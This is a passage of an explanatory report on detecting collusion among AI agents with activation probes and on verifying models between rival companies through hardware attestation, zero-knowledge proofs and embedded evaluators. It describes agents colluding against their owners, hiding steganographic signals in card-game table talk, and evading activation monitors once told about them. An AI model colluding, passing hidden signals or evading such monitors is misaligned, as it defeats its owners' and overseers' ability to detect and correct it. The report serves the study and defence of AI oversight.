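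The choice between Peak Suspicion and Deception Split affects which groups raise an alarm. For honest groups of four, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 2.81 for Peak Suspicion and 2.93 for Deception Split. Scores of 3.5, 0, 0 and 0 give a Peak Suspicion of 3.5, which raises an alarm, and a Deception Split of 1.75, which does not. With scores of 2.5, 2.5, −0.5 and −0.5, Peak Suspicion is 2.5 and Deception Split is 3.0, so only Deception Split raises an alarm.

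The same problem arises over time. If agents collude rarely but give a strong signal when they do, the auditor should look at each agent's highest score so far. If they collude constantly but give a weak signal, the auditor should add up the scores. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case and think there probably isn't one.

They also describe how to check for collusion after every round without accumulating false alarms. The monitor multiplies the evidence from each round into a running total that starts at 1. If the evidence has the right mathematical form, an honest group's total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the discussion lasts. They leave testing this method to future work.

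### NARCBench

To compare these methods, Rose and colleagues created a benchmark called NARCBench, which has three tiers. Each group has four agents that run on the same model. In half the runs, two of them receive a private channel and instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues trained the probes only on the first tier, Core, and applied them to the other two tiers without further training.

The table reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each figure is for whichever of the five methods did best with that model.

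| Tier | Task | Runs | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | A committee votes on a case; colluders push the worse option | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transfer | Six other schemes, such as approving sabotaged code or inflating a share price | 72 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Stego | Blackjack, with hidden signals in table talk | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

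In Stego, one colluder keeps track of which cards have been dealt and tells its partner when to bet more. The two privately agree on a new code for each of the 20 collusive runs, then use it in small talk that the honest players can also read. Strong Claude models could not distinguish these conversations from honest ones unless they first saw a few examples of the kind of signalling involved. When Claude Sonnet instead saw examples from the data used to train the probes, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive runs.

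The probes had not been trained on any card games either, so their success on Stego is impressive. But choosing the best method after seeing the results makes a monitor look better than it would be in use, because an auditor would have to choose in advance, and scores can differ greatly between methods. With GPT-OSS-20B on Stego, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split 0.40, which is worse than guessing. With Qwen3-32B on Transfer, Deception Split scored 0.88 and Activation Alignment 0.48.

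A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly when few false alarms are allowed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method on Transfer caught only 38% of collusive runs. This figure is rough because Transfer has at most 36 honest runs per model, so a single false alarm already gives a rate of nearly 3%.

On Transfer, collusion was harder to detect in larger groups. Rose and colleagues repeated the test using Qwen3-32B with eight agents, of which two to four colluded. The best method's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the number of colluders. On Stego, it stayed at practically 1.

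The colluders in NARCBench are all told to collude, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not told to work together. Rose and colleagues therefore also tried the probes in a setting designed by Shi and colleagues, where two agents must approve or reject each other's work. A bug limits message length, so neither agent can send enough for the other to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway, which Rose and colleagues counted as collusion. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than guessing.

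The agents mentioned the collusion in only 2 of those 229 rounds when they explained or reflected on their verdicts, so text monitors might miss nearly all of it. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may simply have judged poorly, in which case there was no secret for a monitor to find. Mohsin and Rahman report nearly the opposite after testing their own probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues released. The probe did no better than guessing, but a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. How much the text reveals evidently depends on the case, and neither result suggests that probes can reliably find collusion that nobody asked for.

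### Detection without examples of collusion

An auditor can only train a probe like this on known examples of collusion, and the next case may differ from them. Two other methods do not need such examples.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, a system that detects compromised agents from their activations. It averages the final-layer activations from normal work and flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. About 50 normal examples were enough for a good average. In tests with hidden malicious instructions, manipulated tools and false memories, AcMAS caught 92% to 95% of the compromised agents, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 7%. It could also push a compromised agent's activations back towards the average, which cut the success rate of attacks to about 4%.

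These agents were victims of an attacker, not a group that had decided to work together, and AcMAS assesses each agent separately. Its false-alarm rate is also high for everyday use. If the hotel group's forty purchasing agents were all working normally, a single check would wrongly flag about two of them.

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) compare agents with each other. They use a recent technique that translates a model's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it doesn't say them. Their detector, J-PACT, looks for pairs of agents that share words more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group, so topics that everyone is discussing cancel out. The whole run gets the score of its most suspicious pair.

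Averaged over four models, J-PACT's AUROC was 0.921 on Core and 0.991 on Stego, compared with 0.993 and 0.999 for NARCBench's probes. On Transfer it was 0.519, close to chance. The agents in Transfer have different roles, such as developer and reviewer, so two honest agents may share concepts because of their jobs. J-PACT might suit the hotel group's forty purchasing agents, which have similar tasks, but it would be less useful for a negotiation between a buyer and a seller. It also requires every agent to run on the same model, because the activations of different models can't be compared directly.

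Molinari and Bettineschi also looked at the words themselves, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those unusually common among the colluders.

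Their experiment on the card game is more convincing. In the model playing the colluder that receives the signals, they swapped the parts of the activations that correspond to "hot" (a high count) and "negative" (a low one). The share of low counts that the model interpreted as high rose from 2% to 57%. Swapping the parts for random pairs of words had no such effect. The technique had therefore found something the model used to decode the message, not just a side effect of decoding it.

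### Told to collude, or decided to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder is instructed to collude and no honest agent is. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent then decides to do. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that receive the same instruction and refuse. The context of these refusers also includes a one-sentence note saying that they have decided not to take part.

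Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions, mostly based on NARCBench's cases, and 1,476 code reviews. The main model is Qwen3-14B. They trained a probe the same way as NARCBench's, but it could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt the detection step of AcMAS, whose code is not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents with no special instructions.

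Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on data that included refusers as examples of innocent agents, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had mostly detected the instruction and whether the refusal note was present.

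The test without the instruction is not entirely fair, because the probe was never trained on colluders' messages in such a context. The drop was also smaller elsewhere, to 0.75 on code reviews and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. But other results point the same way. The probe flagged 59% of discussions where the colluders had the instruction but never acted on it. When it ran as a live alarm, it usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived.

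Mohsin and Rahman also criticise scoring monitors after the vote, because a monitor can then detect successful collusion from the result. A rule that flagged any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. They say that NARCBench's Core tier has this weakness, and they scored their own probes before the vote.

In a test of whether activations reveal an agent's decision at all, every agent received the same instruction and chose whether to join the scheme. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell clear joiners from refusers can't rely on the instruction, because both groups received it. The table compares this free-choice probe with the one that Mohsin and Rahman trained to tell instructed colluders from innocent examples, which included refusers.

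| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Free-choice probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, without the instruction | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that freely joined and agents that freely refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights and agents trained on honest cooperation | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The free-choice probe's 0.73 suggests that the activations contain some information about the decision, but the probe is a weak alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts, compared with 86% for the probe trained on instructed colluders. More training examples didn't help. Many of its worst false alarms came from honest agents coordinating in private, so it may partly detect agreement in general.

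In the experiment behind the last row of the table, no agent was told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on the replies of honest, coordinating agents. The first copy voted for the wrong option 96% of the time and the second never did. Both probes separated the two copies well, even in public messages written before any colluder had argued for the wrong option. A collusive goal can therefore show up in the activations even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

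This doesn't mean that either probe would have worked as an alarm. The probe trained on instructed colluders, with its threshold from the earlier tests, flagged every run with a collusive goal, but also 21% of the runs with the honest copy. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with a collusive goal. The experiment also had only ten cases. And a probe might have detected some other trace of the model's training on colluders' replies, such as their style.

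Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly detect an active goal that the agent has not rejected. As evidence, they erased the direction that the probe measures from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. This reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. But adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

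A monitor that detects instructions could still catch a prompt injection that the hotel group would not think to look for. But if the auditor can already read an agent's entire context, looking for the instruction there is simpler. Such a monitor could also lead to punishing the wrong agent, because an agent that received a criminal proposal and turned it down could look much like one that accepted.

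The same doubt applies to Molinari and Bettineschi's detector. Their colluding pairs shared concepts that the other agents lacked, but had also received an instruction that the others had not. The researchers did not test pairs that had received the instruction and refused.

### When collusion is rare

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a company runs 10,000 honest episodes and 10 collusive ones, and uses the free-choice probe with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 45%. It can expect:

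- 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms
- 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 detections, so 4 or 5 collusive episodes caught

Only about 4% of the alarms are real. If the company automatically shut down every group that set off an alarm, it would stop more than twenty honest groups for each collusive one and still miss more than half of the collusion.

The monitor can still be useful if people investigate its alarms. They would review about 105 episodes instead of 10,010 and find 4 or 5 cases, whereas a random sample of 105 episodes would include a case about a tenth of the time. A second check that works differently, such as a careful reading of the agents' messages and reasoning, could then remove many of the false alarms.

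The company could also raise the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the free-choice probe caught 24% of attempts. The company would then get 10 false alarms and between 2 and 3 detections. About one alarm in five would be real, but the company would miss about three quarters of the collusion. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm an undetected case does and how much an investigation costs.

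These calculations optimistically assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same in use. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their strongest probe from committee discussions to code reviews without adjusting it, the rate rose from 1% to 2.5%, and in the other direction it rose to 4%. At 4%, the company would have 400 false alarms instead of 100. The company could set a new threshold using examples of honest work on the new task, which are much easier to get than examples of collusion.

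The detection rate may also fall if agents know about the monitor. Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a program was examining their activations, and the share of attempts detected fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55%. Adjusting the threshold recovered much of the loss. But these agents had only a sentence of instructions, and agents trained against the monitor might evade it much better.

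### Access to every agent

All of these methods require the activations of every agent in the group. Rose and colleagues list settings where such access is realistic. A company may run all the agents in its own product on models it controls. Developers and outside evaluators may have access to a model while they test it before release. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights are public, can record its activations, and the developer of a closed model can run probes on it.

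Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Xu and colleagues report that their detection step took about 0.2% as long as running the model. But each kind of model needs its own probe, or in AcMAS its own average of normal activations. An auditor could perhaps standardise the scores from different models and combine them, as Peak Suspicion and Deception Split require. NARCBench doesn't test this, because all the agents in a group run on the same model. Activation Alignment, like J-PACT, would not work across different models.

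In the negotiation over bed sheets, no single developer can probe both agents. Suppose the two agents are colluding against their owners, and each has a score of 2. For a single agent, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 2.33, so neither developer would flag its agent. An auditor with both scores could add them and divide by √2, which keeps the standard deviation at 1 if the scores are independent. The result is 2.83, well above the threshold. To do this, the auditor needs access to the internals of two rival companies' models, or at least a score from each company that it has reason to trust.

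## Inspection between owners who do not trust each other

A company has little reason to open its model to an auditor who also works for its rival, and even less to open it to the other side of a negotiation. The hotel group and the mill rent their models, and each developer can read only its own model's activations, so any inspection needs the consent of two competing developers.

The developers have good reasons to refuse. Details of how a company built its model could help a competitor catch up, and anyone who copies the weights has the model itself. A copy also makes attacks easier, since an attacker can privately test manipulative messages until one works. If the mill obtained the hotel's whole agent, it could find the price ceiling with a few trial offers.

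Trade secrets seem to be the biggest practical obstacle to inspection. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to its model's risks. A company that protects its secrets may therefore hide what an inspector most needs to see.

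### Open weights, inspectors and shared scores

The simplest arrangement is to publish the weights. The mill, or an expert it hires, can then download the hotel's model, test it and attach probes to it instead of relying on someone else's description. The mill still has to trust that the hotel's agent runs on this model and not on a modified copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes ways to check this by comparing activations or sampled text, which take far less computation than cryptographic proof. A bigger drawback of publishing the weights is that the developer permanently gives up its secrets.

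Alternatively, both developers could open their models to one inspector, who tells each side only whether the other's model passed. This keeps each developer's secrets from the other and lets the inspector combine evidence from both agents. Both sides have to trust the inspector's honesty, competence and security, and the main expense is paying skilled people for their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. But if each inspector sees only one company, two colluding agents could each score just below the threshold and pass.

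The developers could also keep their models closed and exchange only monitor scores. Each would run an agreed probe on its own model, which takes very little computing time, and send the result to an auditor. But the auditor cannot verify a score by itself, so a developer could misreport it. In the earlier example, both agents score 2, and their combined score of 2.83 raises an alarm. If one developer reports 0.5 instead, the combined score falls to 1.77, below the threshold of 2.33. Sharing scores therefore works only if each developer can prove that it ran the right probe on the right model.

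### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area whose contents the computer's operator cannot read or change. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software when the program starts and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect.

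*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how confidential computing works for language models. The main processor and the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the reports check out. The weights, prompts and activations stay protected throughout. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still called the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation. However, the Blackwell system also encrypts the links between GPUs, which is enough for running many models, though training runs can span thousands of chips.

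A fingerprint of the program does not automatically cover the weights, which are usually in a separate, very large file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes fingerprinting the weights on the GPU that will use them, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the run.

Attestation adds little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of less than 7% for running a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete attestation took about 1.2 seconds, a negligible delay in a negotiation that lasts hours.

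The mill has to trust the manufacturer, and also the cloud company that houses the machine, since someone with physical access might be able to break the seal. Attackers can also sometimes work out protected data from a chip's power use or timing. Two firms in one country may accept these risks, but hostile states probably wouldn't if the manufacturer were based in one of them.

The same hardware can run an audit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes audits in which the regulator cannot see the model and the operator cannot see the tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed Llama-3 model. The prototype was slow and expensive, largely because it had to run on ordinary processors. Its designers estimated that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

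### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that a particular model produced a particular output. *NanoZK* (2026) does this one layer at a time:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model and records a fingerprint of each layer's result.
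3. It produces a proof for each layer that the committed weights turn that layer's input into its output.
4. The other side checks every proof and compares the commitment with that of the model the developer announced.

The mill has to trust only the mathematics and whoever confirmed that the commitment belongs to a tested model, not a chip maker or a cloud company. But the proofs take a long time to produce. The table includes figures from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a developer trained a model. The tests used different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

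| Source of the figure | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, citing Chen and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | One token | 2,646 seconds |
| *DiFR*, citing the system zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, testing zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
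| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds, without a GPU |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

*DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from the 13-billion-weight model would take about 23 days to compute the commitments and 18 days to prove. This estimate seems too high, because a developer can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment, and can process a finished reply in one pass instead of one token at a time.

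Leading models are probably much larger than any in the table. In *zkLLMPoT*'s tests, a model with 104 times as many weights took only 8.3 times as long. A model with a trillion weights would need about a quarter of an hour for 512 tokens if that pattern continued, or almost three hours if the time grew in proportion to size. The hotel and the mill couldn't do this for every message, but they might do it for the message that accepts the contract.

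Checking a proof is much faster than producing one, and takes 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method in which proving and checking each take only milliseconds, because it checks only selected parts of the computation. However, each of its proofs reveals some of the model's weights, so a rival could presumably collect much of the model by requesting enough proofs.

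The mill can also learn very little from a correct proof. In *NanoZK*, the developer keeps both the model's weights and its input secret. The mill would learn that the approved model wrote "we will pay in full" but not what prompt it was given, and a language model will write almost anything with the right prompt.

### When both agents run approved models

Suppose the hotel group and the mill will deal only with agents that run on approved models. Using attestation, they could proceed as follows:

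1. An auditor tests both models and publishes a fingerprint of each model's weights and of the software that runs it.
2. The mill sends the hotel's machine a new random number.
3. The hotel's machine returns a signed report with that number, its own fingerprint and the public key for the connection. The number rules out an old report, and the key ties the report to the machine that sends the messages.
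4. The mill checks the manufacturer's signature and looks for the fingerprint on the auditor's list.
5. The two sides swap roles and repeat the check.

Each side now knows which model it is dealing with, but not what the owner told that model to do. The mill would receive the same report whether the hotel group told its agent to pay in full or to invent complaints and hold back a fifth of the money, so cheating is still the hotel group's best choice.

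Even the same model with the same instructions can behave differently, as it did when Mohsin and Rahman let agents choose whether to collude.

The hotel group could have the hardware fingerprint the instructions too, but the instructions contain its $14 ceiling. To keep the ceiling private, it could publish fixed instructions with a blank for the price and have the sealed software accept only a number there. The mill could then read everything except the ceiling. This still wouldn't cover what the agent reads after it starts, such as search results, notes from earlier deals or hidden instructions in a message. It also wouldn't cover any tools that run on other machines. Even an honest agent can't guarantee payment if the hotel group's accountants can cancel a bank transfer.

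Attestation is more useful for a short program whose behaviour people can work out from its code. The hotel group could deposit $115,000 with a program that releases the money once an independent laboratory approves the sheets. The mill would need proof that this program controls the money, but which model negotiated the price would no longer matter much. This is a practical version of the binding, conditional promise that Tennenholtz's programs make possible, though it can't guarantee that the laboratory is honest or that the mill makes the sheets.

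### What a probe would have to certify

The mill needs evidence about the agent's intentions when no short program can carry out the promise. An interpretability test could provide that evidence if agents that will honour the deal pass it much more often than agents that will cheat.

The test doesn't have to be very accurate to make honouring the deal the better choice. Suppose a probe for cheating on contracts did only as well as Mohsin and Rahman's free-choice probe, catching 45% of cheats with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the mill cooperated only with agents that passed. The hotel would average 3 × 0.99 − 1 = 1.97 by honouring the deal and 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 by cheating.

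But the hotel group could write several sets of cheating instructions and try them on the probe in private. If each has an independent 55% chance of passing, there is a 91% chance that at least one of three will pass. Cheating is then worth about 2.73, and the probe no longer deters it. So the certificate would have to give an error rate for owners who are trying to beat the test. Keeping the probe secret inside sealed hardware and limiting the number of attempts would both help.

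The result would also have to cover the agent's actual instructions and memory, and stay valid until the agent acts. The hotel pays within thirty days of a delivery in March, long after the talks, and its owner could change the agent's instructions before it pays. A second reading on the day of payment would come too late, because the mill would already have shipped the sheets. Finally, the certificate must not reveal the price ceiling, which may be hard to separate from the agent's plans.

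No current method can certify all this. Existing probes for collusion partly detect instructions instead of decisions, and their error rates vary between tasks. Finding a score that reliably predicts whether an agent will keep a promise is harder than proving that the score was computed correctly. A simple probe only adds up weighted activations, so it would add little work to proving what the model computed.

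### How far verification has got

Technical work on verification between rivals has mostly produced prototypes and feasibility studies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys ways that hardware might help states verify a treaty, but does not test them. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not let either state check the other's reports.

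Companies have gone further with human inspectors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

This promised much more than earlier outside tests had offered. That month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities over ten business days through the same kind of connection that customers use. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which did not assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties. Closer access had some precedent, since METR had received internal documents and interviewed key employees for a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025.

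Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV, this access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

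The first results came out in November. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the evaluators could disagree in public, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind the main assessment.

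OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from several accounts of their agreements.

| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
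|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
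| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. But Transluce, an assessor, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can request redactions, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

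NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

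Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Commercial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

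*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) concludes that companies have not fully kept their commitments, because even well-meaning ones have intellectual property to hide. That seems fair, though Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge than OpenAI has. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposes legally requiring embedded evaluators, which would at least stop a company from ending the arrangement whenever it became inconvenient.

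These programmes still don't provide what the hotel and the mill need. METR works inside both companies, but it assesses each one separately and does not compare the activations of agents that meet in a negotiation. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire is the only one whose announced main task is reading model internals, and it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. At Anthropic, the ban on seeing the architecture would probably make it hard for an outsider to build probes.

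### One inspector as a single point of failure

An inspector with access to several companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information either time.

Using more inspectors doesn't necessarily reduce the expected damage. Suppose ten developers share one inspector, which has a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes them all. If each developer hires its own inspector with the same 2% risk, the chance of at least one breach rises to 18%, but the expected number of exposed developers is 0.2 a year in both cases. A shared inspector can also spend more on security. The argument for several inspectors is that losing every developer's secrets at once may be much worse than losing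 them one at a time, and that attackers have more reason to target a shared inspector.

Attestation involves a similar choice. *Attestable Audits* suggests running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, which makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose there are three vendors, each with an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw that lets an attacker forge results and steal data. If the mill demands matching results from all three, an attacker can forge them only if all three are flawed, a chance of about 0.01%. But a single flaw is enough to leak the model, and the chance of at least one is 14%.

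All of these systems also rely on digital signatures. If attackers could forge a manufacturer's signature, they could make any model look approved. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* (December 2026) that US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Software companies can replace a broken signature method with an update, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that replacing a method built into a chip requires new hardware.

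An agent that learns to evade a shared probe at one company can evade it at every other company that uses it. This risk is a good reason to standardise how companies prove their results without making them all use the same test. Auditors could also use several probes and keep some of them secret.

### Certificates that help agents recognise each other

A certificate that identifies the hotel's model to the mill's agent could also make collusion easier. If both agents learn that they run on the same model, each has reason to expect the other to choose as it does. The link that Duclaux and colleagues found between transparency and collusion is consistent with this.

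Duclaux and colleagues treat what each agent can observe as a design choice. The mill's security software could therefore check the certificate and block unapproved models without passing the details to the mill's agent. The certificate could also be less specific. If the auditor's list has twenty models, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the hotel's model is on it without showing which one it is.

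Even with these measures, agents can recognise each other by their writing style or by asking. But the measures do ensure that the inspection adds little to what the agents could find out anyway, while the owners and the auditor still get the full result. The mill's agent is less able to judge its counterpart for itself, but in a purchase of bed sheets the mill can make that judgement before the talks begin.
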